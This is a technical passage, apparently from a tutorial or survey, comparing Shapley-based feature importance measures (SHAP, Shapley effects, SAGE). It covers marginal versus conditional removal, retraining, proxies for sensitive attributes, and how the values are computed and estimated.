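The variance term is the value function for Shapley effects. The covariance term is positive if the model's predictions tend to vary too little in the direction of $F(X_S)$, and negative if they tend to vary too much. In the linear model, it contributes 0 for $X_1$, 0.5 for $X_2$ and −2 for $X_3$. Adding these to the Shapley effects of 4, 0.25 and 1 gives the SAGE scores of 4, 0.75 and −1.

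If the model predicts the true average of $Y$ given each input, its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the features. The covariance term is then zero, so the two measures give identical scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state the corresponding limit, which is that a fitted model's SAGE values approach the Shapley effects of the true average as the model approaches that average.

Covert and colleagues overstate the result when they say this is the only case in which the measures coincide. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$ plus noise, the features are independent and standard normal, and the model is $X_1 + 1$. The model leaves out $X_2$, yet both measures give $X_1$ a score of 1 and $X_2$ a score of 0. Agreement between the measures therefore doesn't prove that the model is good.

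When a model overfits, its SAGE scores on new data differ from its Shapley effects. On the training data, our least-squares model had SAGE scores of 4, 0.25 and 1, the same as its Shapley effects. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the covariance term is zero there but not on new data.

A change in the data after training can have the same effect. If $X_1$ stops influencing $Y$ but the features keep their distribution, the mean absolute SHAP value of $X_1$ stays at 1.60 and its Shapley effect stays at 4, while its SAGE score falls from 4 to −4. The label-free measures respond to changes in the features, but they can still mislead. If the standard deviation of $X_3$ doubles, both measures rank $X_3$ equal first with $X_1$. The SAGE score of $X_3$ falls to −4, because the model now adds four times as much unwanted variance to its predictions.

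### Averaging the scores for the true class

For classifiers, there is a way to average signed SHAP values without losing everything to cancellation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, explain the probability $f_y(x)$ that the model gives to each example's true class $y$, and average the scores over the labelled data:

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\phi_i(f_Y(X))\big]$$

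The output to explain now depends on the label. A feature that raises the probability of readmission gets a positive score if the patient comes back and a negative one if not, so its average is positive if it tends to be right. The scores add up to

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_Y(X)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_Y(X')\big],$$

where $X'$ is an input drawn independently of the label. The first term is the accuracy we would get by drawing each predicted class at random from the model's probabilities. The second is the accuracy of doing so with the probabilities for an unrelated input, which depends on how common the classes are. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which uses the same average, points out that this differs from the usual accuracy of always predicting the most probable class.

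This average is a loss-level measure, although it looks like an average of prediction scores. It equals SAGE with a loss of one minus the probability of the true class. Regression has no direct counterpart, because the predicted number doesn't depend on the label and the signed average is again zero.

Frye and colleagues tested the measure on survey data about drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a new forest for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions and used the Shapley formula to divide the forests' accuracy among the ten drugs. The results agreed with the original forest's true-class averages under conditional removal. With so few binary features, they could estimate the conditional averages directly from the data, which is rarely possible with larger feature sets.

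Unlike squared error and log loss, the measure rewards overconfidence. Suppose half of all patients are over 70, with an 80% risk of readmission, and the rest have a 20% risk. One model predicts these risks correctly from age, while another predicts 100% for patients over 70 and 0% for the rest.

| Score for age | Correct risks | Overconfident risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.30 | 0.50 |
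| Shapley effect | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| True-class average | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| SAGE, squared error | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Only SAGE gives age a lower score in the overconfident model. The true-class average rises because four patients in five get a higher probability for their actual outcome, and these gains outweigh the drop for the fifth. With log loss, the overconfident model would have an infinite loss, since it gives zero probability to outcomes that happen a fifth of the time.

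Overconfidence changes a SAGE ranking mainly when it affects some features more than others. If a model has the right average but moves every prediction 1.5 times as far from the baseline as it should, the overconfidence multiplies every squared-error SAGE score by 0.75 and the order stays the same. If the factor exceeds 2, all the nonzero scores turn negative and their order reverses, while the order of the Shapley effects doesn't change.

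### How often do the rankings differ in practice?

Most of the available evidence comes from comparisons among label-free measures. Covert and colleagues list mean absolute SHAP among the alternatives to SAGE and note that it isn't related to performance, but they leave it out of their experiments.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares mean absolute SHAP with the average size of each feature's *main effect*, the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. Across five datasets, the rank correlations between the two measures averaged 0.91, 0.93 and 0.93 for three kinds of model. The lowest correlation was 0.76, for a tree-based model of bike rentals. The paper cautions that this agreement doesn't show that the measures match a correct explanation.

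*Vibration Characteristics of Alumina–Steel Axially Functionally Graded Fluid-Conveying Pipes* compares mean absolute SHAP with *Sobol total effects* for a neural network that predicts how a pipe vibrates from three inputs, $u$, $k$ and $L/D$. The two measures don't always rank the inputs in the same order. A feature's total effect is the output variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is known. For one output, $u$ ranked first on both measures. For another, the mean absolute SHAP values were 6.94 for $k$, 3.43 for $L/D$ and 2.56 for $u$, but $u$ had the largest total effect. If the inputs are independent, a feature's total effect is its leave-one-out score for the variance and can't be smaller than its Shapley effect, so part of the difference may come from interactions.

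In the thyroid study, mean absolute SHAP values from a random forest and from boosted trees had rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.77 with the standardised coefficients of a logistic regression. For the logistic regression's own SHAP values, the correlation was 0.85. A standardised coefficient is scaled by the feature's standard deviation, whereas mean absolute SHAP in a linear model depends on the feature's average distance from its mean. Rare findings, like the transplant in our example, could account for some of the disagreement.

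None of these comparisons can reveal a feature like $X_3$, because two measures that ignore the label will usually both rank it highly. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that the feature helps the model predict, yet some papers treat it as evidence. *ImPORTance* (2024), a study of shipping ports, describes both SHAP and SAGE as defining importance by predictive power, which is true only of SAGE.

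Other researchers report both kinds of measure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses SHAP to measure the direction and size of a feature's effect on the predictions. It measures the feature's importance to accuracy with a permutation test on validation data, shuffling each feature 30 times. The protocol for *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS*, a study of recurrent strokes, calls for reporting mean absolute SHAP for the models' outputs and SAGE for their AUC.

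### When labels are unnecessary

Sometimes we only want to know what drives a model's outputs. If $X_3$ were a protected characteristic such as race, an auditor would want to know that it accounts for 19% of the variance in the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. This influence could be missing from the SAGE scores. In our linear setting, a feature whose coefficient is exactly twice the correct value has a SAGE score of 0, but its Shapley effect is four times what it would be under the true function.

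Some outputs have no label to compare with. An insurance premium is partly a decision by the company, and a regulator may want to know what determines it without asking whether it is correct. Engineers who study a computer simulation want to explain the output itself. In other cases, labels arrive too late, as with the kidney patients whose outcomes take four years.

For these purposes, mean absolute SHAP has the advantage of being in the units of the model's output. If a hospital's model predicts a number of days, the scores are also in days. Shapley effects are better if the scores must add up to a meaningful total.

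When labels are available, it is worth calculating Shapley effects as well as SAGE. In the earlier example, where the true coefficient of $X_2$ is 1, a SAGE score of 0.75 could mean a fitted coefficient of either 0.5 or 1.5. The Shapley effect is 0.25 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The model relies on $X_2$ too little if the SAGE score is above the Shapley effect, and too much if it is below. The comparison is less conclusive with interactions or correlated features, because the covariance term is then itself a Shapley average over coalitions, but a feature with a large gap between the two scores is still worth checking.

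## Do the values describe the model or the data?

Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores for the linear model with two known faults because its features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give different Shapley values when features depend on one another. The difference is easiest to see when one feature is an exact copy of another.

Suppose $X_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, $X_2$ is a copy of it (such as the same measurement in a second database column), and the label is $Y = X_1$. The models $f = X_1$ and $f = 10X_1 - 9X_2$ give the same output whenever $X_1 = X_2$, so both predict every label perfectly. The table gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$, in that order, for each target. The first two rows are for an example where both features and the label are 2.

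| Target | $f = X_1$, marginal | $f = 10X_1 - 9X_2$, marginal | Either model, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 2, 0 | 20, −18 | 1, 1 |
| Squared error on the example | 4, 0 | 40, −36 | 2, 2 |
| Average squared error | 1, 0 | 10, −9 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Variance of the output | 1, 0 | 10, −9 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The values of 10 and −9 for the average squared error come from marginal removal, which here replaces a missing feature with its average of 0. With no features, the error is 1. With only $X_1$, the output is $10X_1$ and the error is 81. With only $X_2$, the output is $-9X_2$ and the error is 100. With both, the error is 0. $X_1$ raises the error by 80 if it joins first and lowers it by 100 if it joins second, for an average reduction of 10. $X_2$ raises the error by 99 if it joins first and lowers it by 81 if it joins second, for an average reduction of −9. Under conditional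 removal, knowing either feature is as good as knowing both, so whichever joins first removes the whole error.

The scores in each row add up to the same total under both rules, because both give the same output with no features and with all of them. The rules differ only in how they divide that total among the features.

The same thing happens, less dramatically, with ordinary correlations. mlr-org, the group behind the xplainfi package, demonstrates its two versions of SAGE on artificial data where $Y = 2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise. $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $X_1$ but no effect of its own, and $X_4$ is pure noise. A model that had learned this relationship exactly would get these scores:

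| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal removal | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

### The case for marginal removal

Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal removal in 2019 on causal grounds. A model is a program whose output depends only on its inputs. To find out what one input does, we should set that input and let the others vary as they would have anyway, as an experimenter does when assigning a treatment at random. If $f = X_1$, setting $X_2$ does not change the output. Conditional removal treats the value of $X_2$ as evidence about $X_1$, which comes from the data rather than the program. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal value function *interventional* for this reason.

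Marginal removal is attractive in practice because a feature the model doesn't use always scores 0. Covert and colleagues call this its most appealing property and show that it also holds for SAGE. It fails under conditional removal, where $X_2$ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Marginal scores can also reveal that a model is dangerously sensitive to errors in its inputs. The scores of 10 and −9 reflect how strongly this model responds to each feature, even though they look absurd for a perfect model. If someone records $X_2$ with an error of 0.1, the prediction moves by 0.9. The conditional scores of 1/2 each don't show this sensitivity, because they would be the same for a model that simply averaged the two columns.

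The trouble is that marginal scores depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur, such as $X_1 = 2$ with $X_2 = -1$. Training puts no constraint on those outputs. Every model of the form $cX_1 + (1 - c)X_2$ fits the data perfectly, and its marginal scores for the average squared error are $c$ and $1 - c$. Two teams with the same data and equally accurate models could report 1 and 0, or 10 and −9. (Many regression programs penalise large coefficients, which here would favour $c = 1/2$, and then the two removal rules agree.)

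This freedom also allows cheating. Suppose a lender's model relies on a column that records race. The lender could copy the column under an innocent name and have the model read the copy instead. No applicant's prediction changes, but the marginal score for the original column drops to 0.

### The case for conditional removal

Frye and colleagues objected in 2020 that marginal removal tests models on unrealistic inputs and can hide a dependence on sensitive attributes. Covert and colleagues share the concern about unrealistic inputs and give two other reasons for defining SAGE with conditional removal.

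One is that conditional removal keeps the restricted model as close as possible to the original. Let $g(X_S)$ be any substitute for $f$ that uses only the features in $S$. Its average squared distance from $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S] - g(X_S))^2\big]$$

The first part doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g$ is the conditional average. A worse substitute can exaggerate the harm done by removing a feature. When we remove $X_2$ from $10X_1 - 9X_2$, the marginal substitute is $10X_1$, which differs from the original output by $9X_1$. The conditional substitute is $X_1$, which equals the original output. Covert and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers.

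Their other reason is that conditional removal keeps an optimal model optimal. If $f$ gives the true average of $Y$ for every input, the conditional substitute gives the true average of $Y$ given only $X_S$. No other removal rule has this property, which is needed to interpret SAGE scores as information about the label.

The argument from probability that Covert and colleagues make for conditional removal, which we met earlier, rests on a short calculation. Suppose that every $F(x_S)$ is an estimate of $Y$ under one distribution $q$. The estimate from all the features is $f(x)$, and this fixes the rest:

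$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_q[Y \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,\mathbb{E}_q[Y \mid X]\,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}_q[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

This is conditional removal under $q$. The natural choice for $q$ is the true data distribution, but some other rules are consistent with an artificial one. Replacing missing features with fixed values is consistent with a distribution in which the features always have those values. Quantitative Input Influence, which draws each missing feature separately, is consistent with one in which all features are independent.

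Marginal removal isn't generally consistent with any single distribution, because it draws the missing features together but ignores their dependence on the features kept. Suppose the model is $f = X_1X_2$ and $X_2$ is still a copy of $X_1$. When neither feature is known, the output is the average of $X_1^2$, which is 1. Once $X_1$ is known, marginal removal multiplies it by the average of $X_2$, which is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of $X_1$. Under any single distribution, an estimate that is certain to be 0 after we learn $X_1$ would also be 0 before we learn it.

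Conditional removal needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which nobody knows exactly for real data. mlr-org warns that the method for sampling from this distribution can significantly affect the results, and that there is little guidance on which method to use.

### Does the purpose decide?

Hugh Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither rule is better in general, because an explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They gave credit risk as an example of the first, since an applicant wants to know which inputs affect the output of the lender's model. Their example of the second was biology, where a researcher uses a model to learn which genes are related to a disease. Two genes may carry the same signal, and the researcher has little interest in the fact that a particular model used only one of them.

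Even an applicant who cares only about the model may need to know how its features are related in the world. The marginal scores for $10X_1 - 9X_2$ suggest that increasing $X_1$ would increase the prediction by ten times as much. But if both columns record the applicant's income, a pay raise changes both, and the prediction rises only by the amount of the raise. Marginal scores describe the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, which an applicant can't always do.

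Many analysts use their software's default removal method rather than choosing one. Covert and colleagues note that marginal removal is the default in the SHAP package, and mlr-org calls the marginal version the standard implementation of SAGE.

When one of the model's decision trees splits on a missing feature, one version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the data that went that way. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation of conditional removal, and it can be very rough. For example, if the trees split only on $X_1$, knowing its copy $X_2$ never changes the path, so $X_2$ scores 0, as it would under marginal removal.

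### Retraining

Both rules start from one fixed model. Retraining fits a new model for every coalition, so it measures what the features could tell any good model. Shapley Net Effects is the name for Lipovetsky and Conklin's 2001 method, which does this with linear regressions. In 2020, Brian Williamson and Jean Feng extended the idea to other kinds of model in a method called SPVIM. Covert and colleagues write the quantity that such methods aim to divide as

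$$v(S) = \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(c, Y)] - \min_{g}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_S), Y)],$$

where $c$ is any constant prediction and $g$ is any function of the features in $S$. They call it *universal predictive power*. The fitted model $f$ doesn't appear in it.

In the linear model with two known faults, the truth is $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$. The best model for any coalition uses the true coefficients of the features it has, so each feature lowers the squared error by the square of its true coefficient:

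| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted model (SAGE) | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |
| Retraining, best possible models | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The second row would be the same whether the fitted model was perfect or useless. A researcher can use it to learn which features are informative, but not to detect that a particular hospital's model misuses $X_3$. Retraining gives each of the two copied columns 1/2, whatever coefficients the original model had.

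If the original model and all the retrained ones are optimal, retraining and conditional removal give the same scores. Real models are not optimal, so the scores also depend on the kind of model. For example, suppose $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution. The best straight line is flat, so Shapley Net Effects gives $X_1$ a score of 0. A method that can fit curves would give it 2, the whole variance of $Y$.

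An analyst could keep the deployed model for the full set of features and retrain only for the smaller coalitions. For our linear model, this gives scores of 3.58, 0.58 and −0.42. The deployed model's excess error of 1.25 now appears only when all three features are present, so the Shapley formula subtracts a third of it from each feature's score. $X_1$ loses as much as $X_3$, even though the model handles $X_1$ perfectly.

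Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept, as a practical point, Christoph Molnar's textbook claim that retraining changes the subject from one model to the learning algorithm. But they reply that a fitted model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data. For squared error and a model that gives the true average of $Y$, they show that the leave-one-out score is the same whether we retrain without the feature or remove it conditionally. They conclude that such methods are comparable because they estimate the same quantity. That is right for someone who studies the process, but the two methods still differ for someone who must approve or reject the fitted model. In our example, the leave-one-out score of $X_3$ is 0 with retraining and −1 without retraining.

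### Average the predictions or the losses?

Loss-level targets require one more choice. Suppose we remove a feature by trying 100 replacement values, which produce 100 predictions. We can average the predictions and take the loss of the average, or take the loss of each prediction and average the losses:

$$\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],\, y\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),\, y)\big]$$

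SAGE averages the predictions over the missing features, then computes the loss. For squared error, averaging the losses instead gives a value that is larger by the variance of the predictions, because $\mathbb{E}[(y - Z)^2] = (y - \mathbb{E}[Z])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z)$ for any varying quantity $Z$. In our linear model, each missing feature adds $w_i^2$ to this variance, where $w_i$ is its fitted coefficient, and including the feature removes that term. Averaging the losses therefore raises every feature's score by $w_i^2$, so the dataset score changes from $2\beta_i w_i - w_i^2$ to $2\beta_i w_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the true coefficient.

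| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dataset, average the predictions | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |
| Whole dataset, average the losses | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Single example with label 1, average the predictions | −1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Single example with label 1, average the losses | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The two orders compare the model with different baselines. When we average the predictions, the baseline always gives the average prediction and has a squared error of 6 over the dataset. When we average the losses, the baseline gives each person the prediction for somebody else chosen at random and has a squared error of 11.25, so it is much easier to beat. In the single example, the model's prediction is worse than the average prediction but better than a typical prediction for somebody else, so the total changes sign.

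Averaging the losses also hides the fault in $X_3$. Real values of $X_3$ add useless variation to the predictions, but random replacement values add just as much, so putting the real ones back seems to do no harm. The same method hides overuse of a good feature. If the true coefficient of $X_2$ is 1 and the model uses 3, $X_2$ scores −3 when we average the predictions and 6 when we average the losses. With the correct coefficient, it would score only 2 when we average the losses.

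The order makes no difference for a loss that is linear in the output, such as one minus the probability of the true class.

Permutation tests shuffle a column, take the loss of each resulting prediction and average the losses. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show how this affects leave-one-out scores when the model gives the true average of $Y$, the loss is squared error and the replacement values come from the conditional distribution. With one replacement value, the score is exactly double what it should be. With $n$ values, and the predictions averaged before taking the loss, it is $(n + 1)/n$ times what it should be, or 1% too large for 100 values. A constant factor doesn't affect the ranking, but for a flawed model the factor differs between features. In our example, the score of $X_1$ doubles while that of $X_2$ rises by a third.

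Covert and colleagues' published algorithm for SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss. Their experiments used 128 to 512 replacement rows, enough to make the leftover error small. xplainfi's marginal version of SAGE also averages predictions, over 100 rows in mlr-org's demonstration.

The SHAP package averages the output of the function being explained, so if that function returns a loss, the package averages losses. The tree-based method behind the operating-room study also computes the loss before averaging over the missing features. An analyst who averages these scores over a dataset therefore won't get SAGE values, even with the same model, data and removal rule. For our linear model, the result would be 8, 1 and 0. SAGE values equal the average of LossSHAP values only if both methods take the average and the loss in the same order.

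### Should unneeded features get credit?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that conditional removal gives credit to redundant features. They propose instead that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others, and they call this the *minimal axiom*.

One argument for the marginal version of SAGE is that an ideal model learns during training to ignore features that add nothing, and marginal removal gives 0 to features that the model ignores. The removal rule therefore doesn't have to identify those features itself.

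Marginal SAGE satisfies only half of the axiom, although they state that it satisfies all of it. It gives no credit to unneeded features, but it can also give none to a needed one. Suppose $Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2$ plus noise, both features have variance 1, their correlation is −0.5, and the model is exactly right. Ignoring the noise term, the squared error is 0.75 with no features, 0.25 with only $X_1$, 1 with only $X_2$, and 0 with both. $X_2$ raises the error by 0.25 when added first and lowers it by 0.25 when added second, so its score is 0, even though no model could predict $Y$ as well without it. With conditional removal, $X_2$ scores about 0.09.

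The axiom also concerns an ideal model rather than a fitted one. Our fitted linear model uses $X_3$, so $X_3$ scores −1 instead of 0. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that a model's reliance on unneeded features fades as the training data grow, and support this with tests on several kinds of model. They acknowledge that the axiom guarantees nothing for a finite sample.

The axiom only works if exact copies are excluded. If $X_2$ duplicates $X_1$, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the axiom would give both a score of 0 even when together they determine $Y$ completely. The suggested fix is to filter out repeated features first. Near-copies would remain, and the axiom allows them tiny positive scores.

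Their main simulation has ten correlated features, five of which determine the outcome: $Y = X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$. With 5,000 samples and boosted decision trees, the methods that satisfy the axiom in their analysis gave an unneeded feature a score of about zero, while conditional SAGE did not. They found the same difference for the year feature in bike rental data, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows whether the year is unneeded there. They therefore added an artificial feature that was correlated with the others but useless by construction, and got the same result.

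Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman make nearly the opposite complaint, that correlated features can get too *little* credit. Their target is leave-one-out with retraining. In a linear model, this score is

$$\beta_i^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid \text{the other features}])^2\big],$$

which shrinks towards zero as the other features become better at predicting $X_i$. They call this *correlation distortion*. They propose axioms under which importance doesn't depend on correlation and equals $\beta_i^2$ in a linear model. One of their remedies divides the leave-one-out score by the second factor above. This works on paper, but with a correlation of 0.99 the factor is only 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in the leave-one-out score becomes an error of 0.5 in the result.

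Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that importance scores shouldn't always be unaffected by correlation between features. For example, a house's floor area and its number of rooms carry mostly the same information. Someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should give both less importance, but someone looking for useful predictors has no reason to.

*Disentangled Feature Importance*, which Wasserman wrote with Jin-Hong Du and Kathryn Roeder, takes another approach. It converts the features into independent hidden variables, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each is tied to each hidden variable. For two features with a correlation of 0.6 and variance 1, we can write

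$$X_1 = aZ_1 + bZ_2, \qquad X_2 = bZ_1 + aZ_2, \qquad a^2 = 0.9,\; b^2 = 0.1,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent. If $Y = X_1$, then $Z_1$ accounts for 0.9 of the variance of $Y$ and $Z_2$ for 0.1. Nine-tenths of the credit for $Z_1$ goes to $X_1$ and one-tenth to $X_2$, and the reverse for $Z_2$. $X_1$ ends up with $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, and $X_2$ with $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$.

| Score when $Y = X_1$ and the correlation is 0.6 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
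| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out with retraining | 0.64 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, corrected for correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The first and last rows match, as they would for any linear relationship with two normally distributed features. Disentangled importance therefore doesn't resolve the objection about unneeded features, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise it for the same false discoveries. Its advantage over Shapley values is that it needs neither a new model for each coalition nor the conditional distributions. However, features can be converted into independent variables in many ways, and the meaning of the scores depends on the conversion chosen.

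The 2026 version of the disentangling paper acknowledges that its scores are unsuitable for selecting features. It recommends leave-one-out and similar measures for deciding which measurements to buy or keep, since a redundant feature is a waste there. Its own scores are meant to describe how a signal reaches a model through several related measurements, such as genes that are active together. On this view, $X_2$'s score of 0.18 is justified because $X_2$ carries the signal, even though $X_1$ carries it better.

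### Shared credit and proxies

A *proxy* is a permitted feature that stands in for a sensitive one. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that uses zip code but not race. With marginal removal, race can score 0 even though the predictions depend on a feature correlated with it. The disentangling paper lists diagnosing proxy behaviour as one use of shared credit.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two racial groups, A and B. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and the rest in the south, and in group B it is the other way round. One model approves everyone from the north and nobody else. Another approves everyone in group A and nobody else. For an approved applicant from group A who lives in the north, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so the features share 0.5:

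| | Race, marginal | District, marginal | Race, conditional | District, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that reads only the district | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Model that reads only race | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Under marginal removal, race scores 0 for the first model, so the model appears not to discriminate, even though it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The conditional score of 0.15 shows that race is related to the model's decisions. But an auditor with only the conditional scores couldn't be sure whether the model uses race directly. The two rules are more useful together, because a proxy produces a score of 0 under marginal removal and a clearly nonzero score under conditional removal.

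Conditional removal can assign a value even to a column that isn't an input to the model, if the auditor has the data and adds the column as a player. This matters because many lenders don't give their models applicants' race.

The pattern can't show whether the link is justified. If the model used income instead of district, and income differed between the groups, race would again get a nonzero conditional score, and someone would have to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan. An auditor also doesn't need Shapley values to find the disparity, since comparing the two groups' approval rates is enough. The scores are useful when a model has many inputs and the auditor wants to know which of them share credit with race.

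## How are the values computed, and what does each target cost?

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, which for 20 features is about a million. Each coalition's value for one prediction is the model's average output when the missing features are filled in from rows of data. With 100 rows, computing the exact Shapley values takes about 105 million runs of the model. The loss on the same example uses the same averages, so it needs the label but no extra runs. The average loss over 1,000 examples needs a thousand times as many runs. At a million runs a second, the prediction or its loss takes 105 seconds, and the average loss takes 29 hours.

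Some shortcuts use the model's structure to find exact values quickly, and others estimate the values from a small sample of coalitions. Some shortcuts work only for certain targets.

### When are exact values feasible?

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. We can see why from the curve $m_i(t)$, the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ when every other feature is present with probability $t$. To find one point on the curve, we set every other feature to its value in the input with probability $t$, and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The features are still independent, so $m_i(t)$ is the difference between two average outputs, one with feature $i$ fixed at its input value and one with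 it drawn at random. The curve is a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$, where $d$ is the number of features, so $d$ points determine it, and the area under it is the Shapley value. With 20 features, computing all the SHAP values takes 800 averages (two at each of 20 points, for each feature) instead of going through about a million coalitions.

SHAP values are therefore quick to compute for linear regression, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, whose average outputs are easy to find. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, computing them is *#P-hard*, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no fast method is known. The result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability. The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so their SHAP values can be computed directly with the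 linear formula.

Conditional removal makes Shapley values harder to compute when features depend on one another. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing them is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its features, if the distribution is given by an ordinary table of data. Averaging the model over the whole table takes one pass, but each coalition requires averaging over a different subset of rows.

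*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies models that are logical formulas, again with independent features. It gives a fast exact algorithm for a class that includes binary decision trees. Other models are rules such as "approve anyone who meets at least one of these sets of requirements". Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for these rules can guarantee a small percentage error in the scores or reliably determine which of two features has the higher score, even if it uses random sampling.

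These results don't rule out useful estimates. Keeping the percentage error small requires a very precise estimate when a score is almost zero, and comparing two scores is hard when they nearly tie. Sampling can estimate the scores of a yes-or-no model to within, say, 0.01, which is accurate enough for most charts.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. It draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the value, and averages these changes over many orders. It works with any model, removal rule and target. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between the value with all features and the value with none.

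To explain a prediction, we need only $d + 1$ runs of the model for each order of the $d$ features. We start from a random row of the data and replace its values with those of the input, one feature at a time. A single row gives a poor estimate of the average prediction, but the errors cancel over many orders. With a nonlinear loss, they don't cancel, so we must average the predictions over many rows before computing the loss. With 100 rows, each order takes about 100 times as many model runs.

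The loss can also need more orders. In the linear model with two known faults, once we average over the replacement values, every order gives the same SHAP values, so one order is enough. For the squared error at $(1, -1, 1)$ with a label of 1, the contribution of $X_1$ ranges from $-4$ to $+2$ depending on the order. Its average is $-1$ and its standard deviation is 1.9, so estimating the score with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 370 random orders. (With three features we would of course go through all six orders instead, but 20 features have more than $10^{18}$.)

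### Fitting a regression to sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP fits the weighted regression described earlier to a sample of coalitions that always includes the empty and full ones. Like permutation sampling, it needs only coalition values, so it works for any target. The result is exact if the sample includes every coalition.

A simple way to make KernelSHAP much more accurate is to evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences $u(S) - u(\bar S)$ between complementary coalitions, so anything that raises both values equally has no effect on the scores, and pairing removes it from the regression.

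If features interact only in pairs, KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exact values from a few coalitions. The squared error of an additive model with marginal removal meets this condition, because squaring a sum produces products of at most two terms. The Shapley value is then the average of include-one and leave-one-out. For $X_1$ in the example above, include-one is 0 and leave-one-out is $-2$, so averaging them gives the correct score of $-1$ without sampling random orders. With 20 features, 42 coalitions are enough to compute all the scores.

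Leverage SHAP, a method by Musco and Witter, samples every coalition size equally often and adjusts the weights in the regression to compensate. By contrast, with 20 features, sampling in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights draws coalitions of size 1 about five times as often as coalitions of size 10. The method is named after *leverage*, a statistical measure of how unusual a row of a regression is, and so how much the fit could lose without it. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proves that this kind of sampling gives accurate estimates from a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In the paper's plots, the method also appears more accurate than the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP package.

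### TreeSHAP and its trouble with losses

TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by working through the leaves of a decision tree. Consider the version for marginal removal, with a single comparison row. For a given leaf, let $A$ be the features on its path whose values in the input lead towards the leaf while those in the comparison row lead away, and let $B$ be the features for which the reverse is true. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. (If some feature leads away from the leaf in both rows, no coalition reaches it.) Suppose the leaf's output is $c$, and $A$ and $B$ have $a$ and $b$ members. Counting the orders in which each feature makes the difference gives

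$$\text{each feature in } A:\; c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}, \qquad \text{each feature in } B:\; -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

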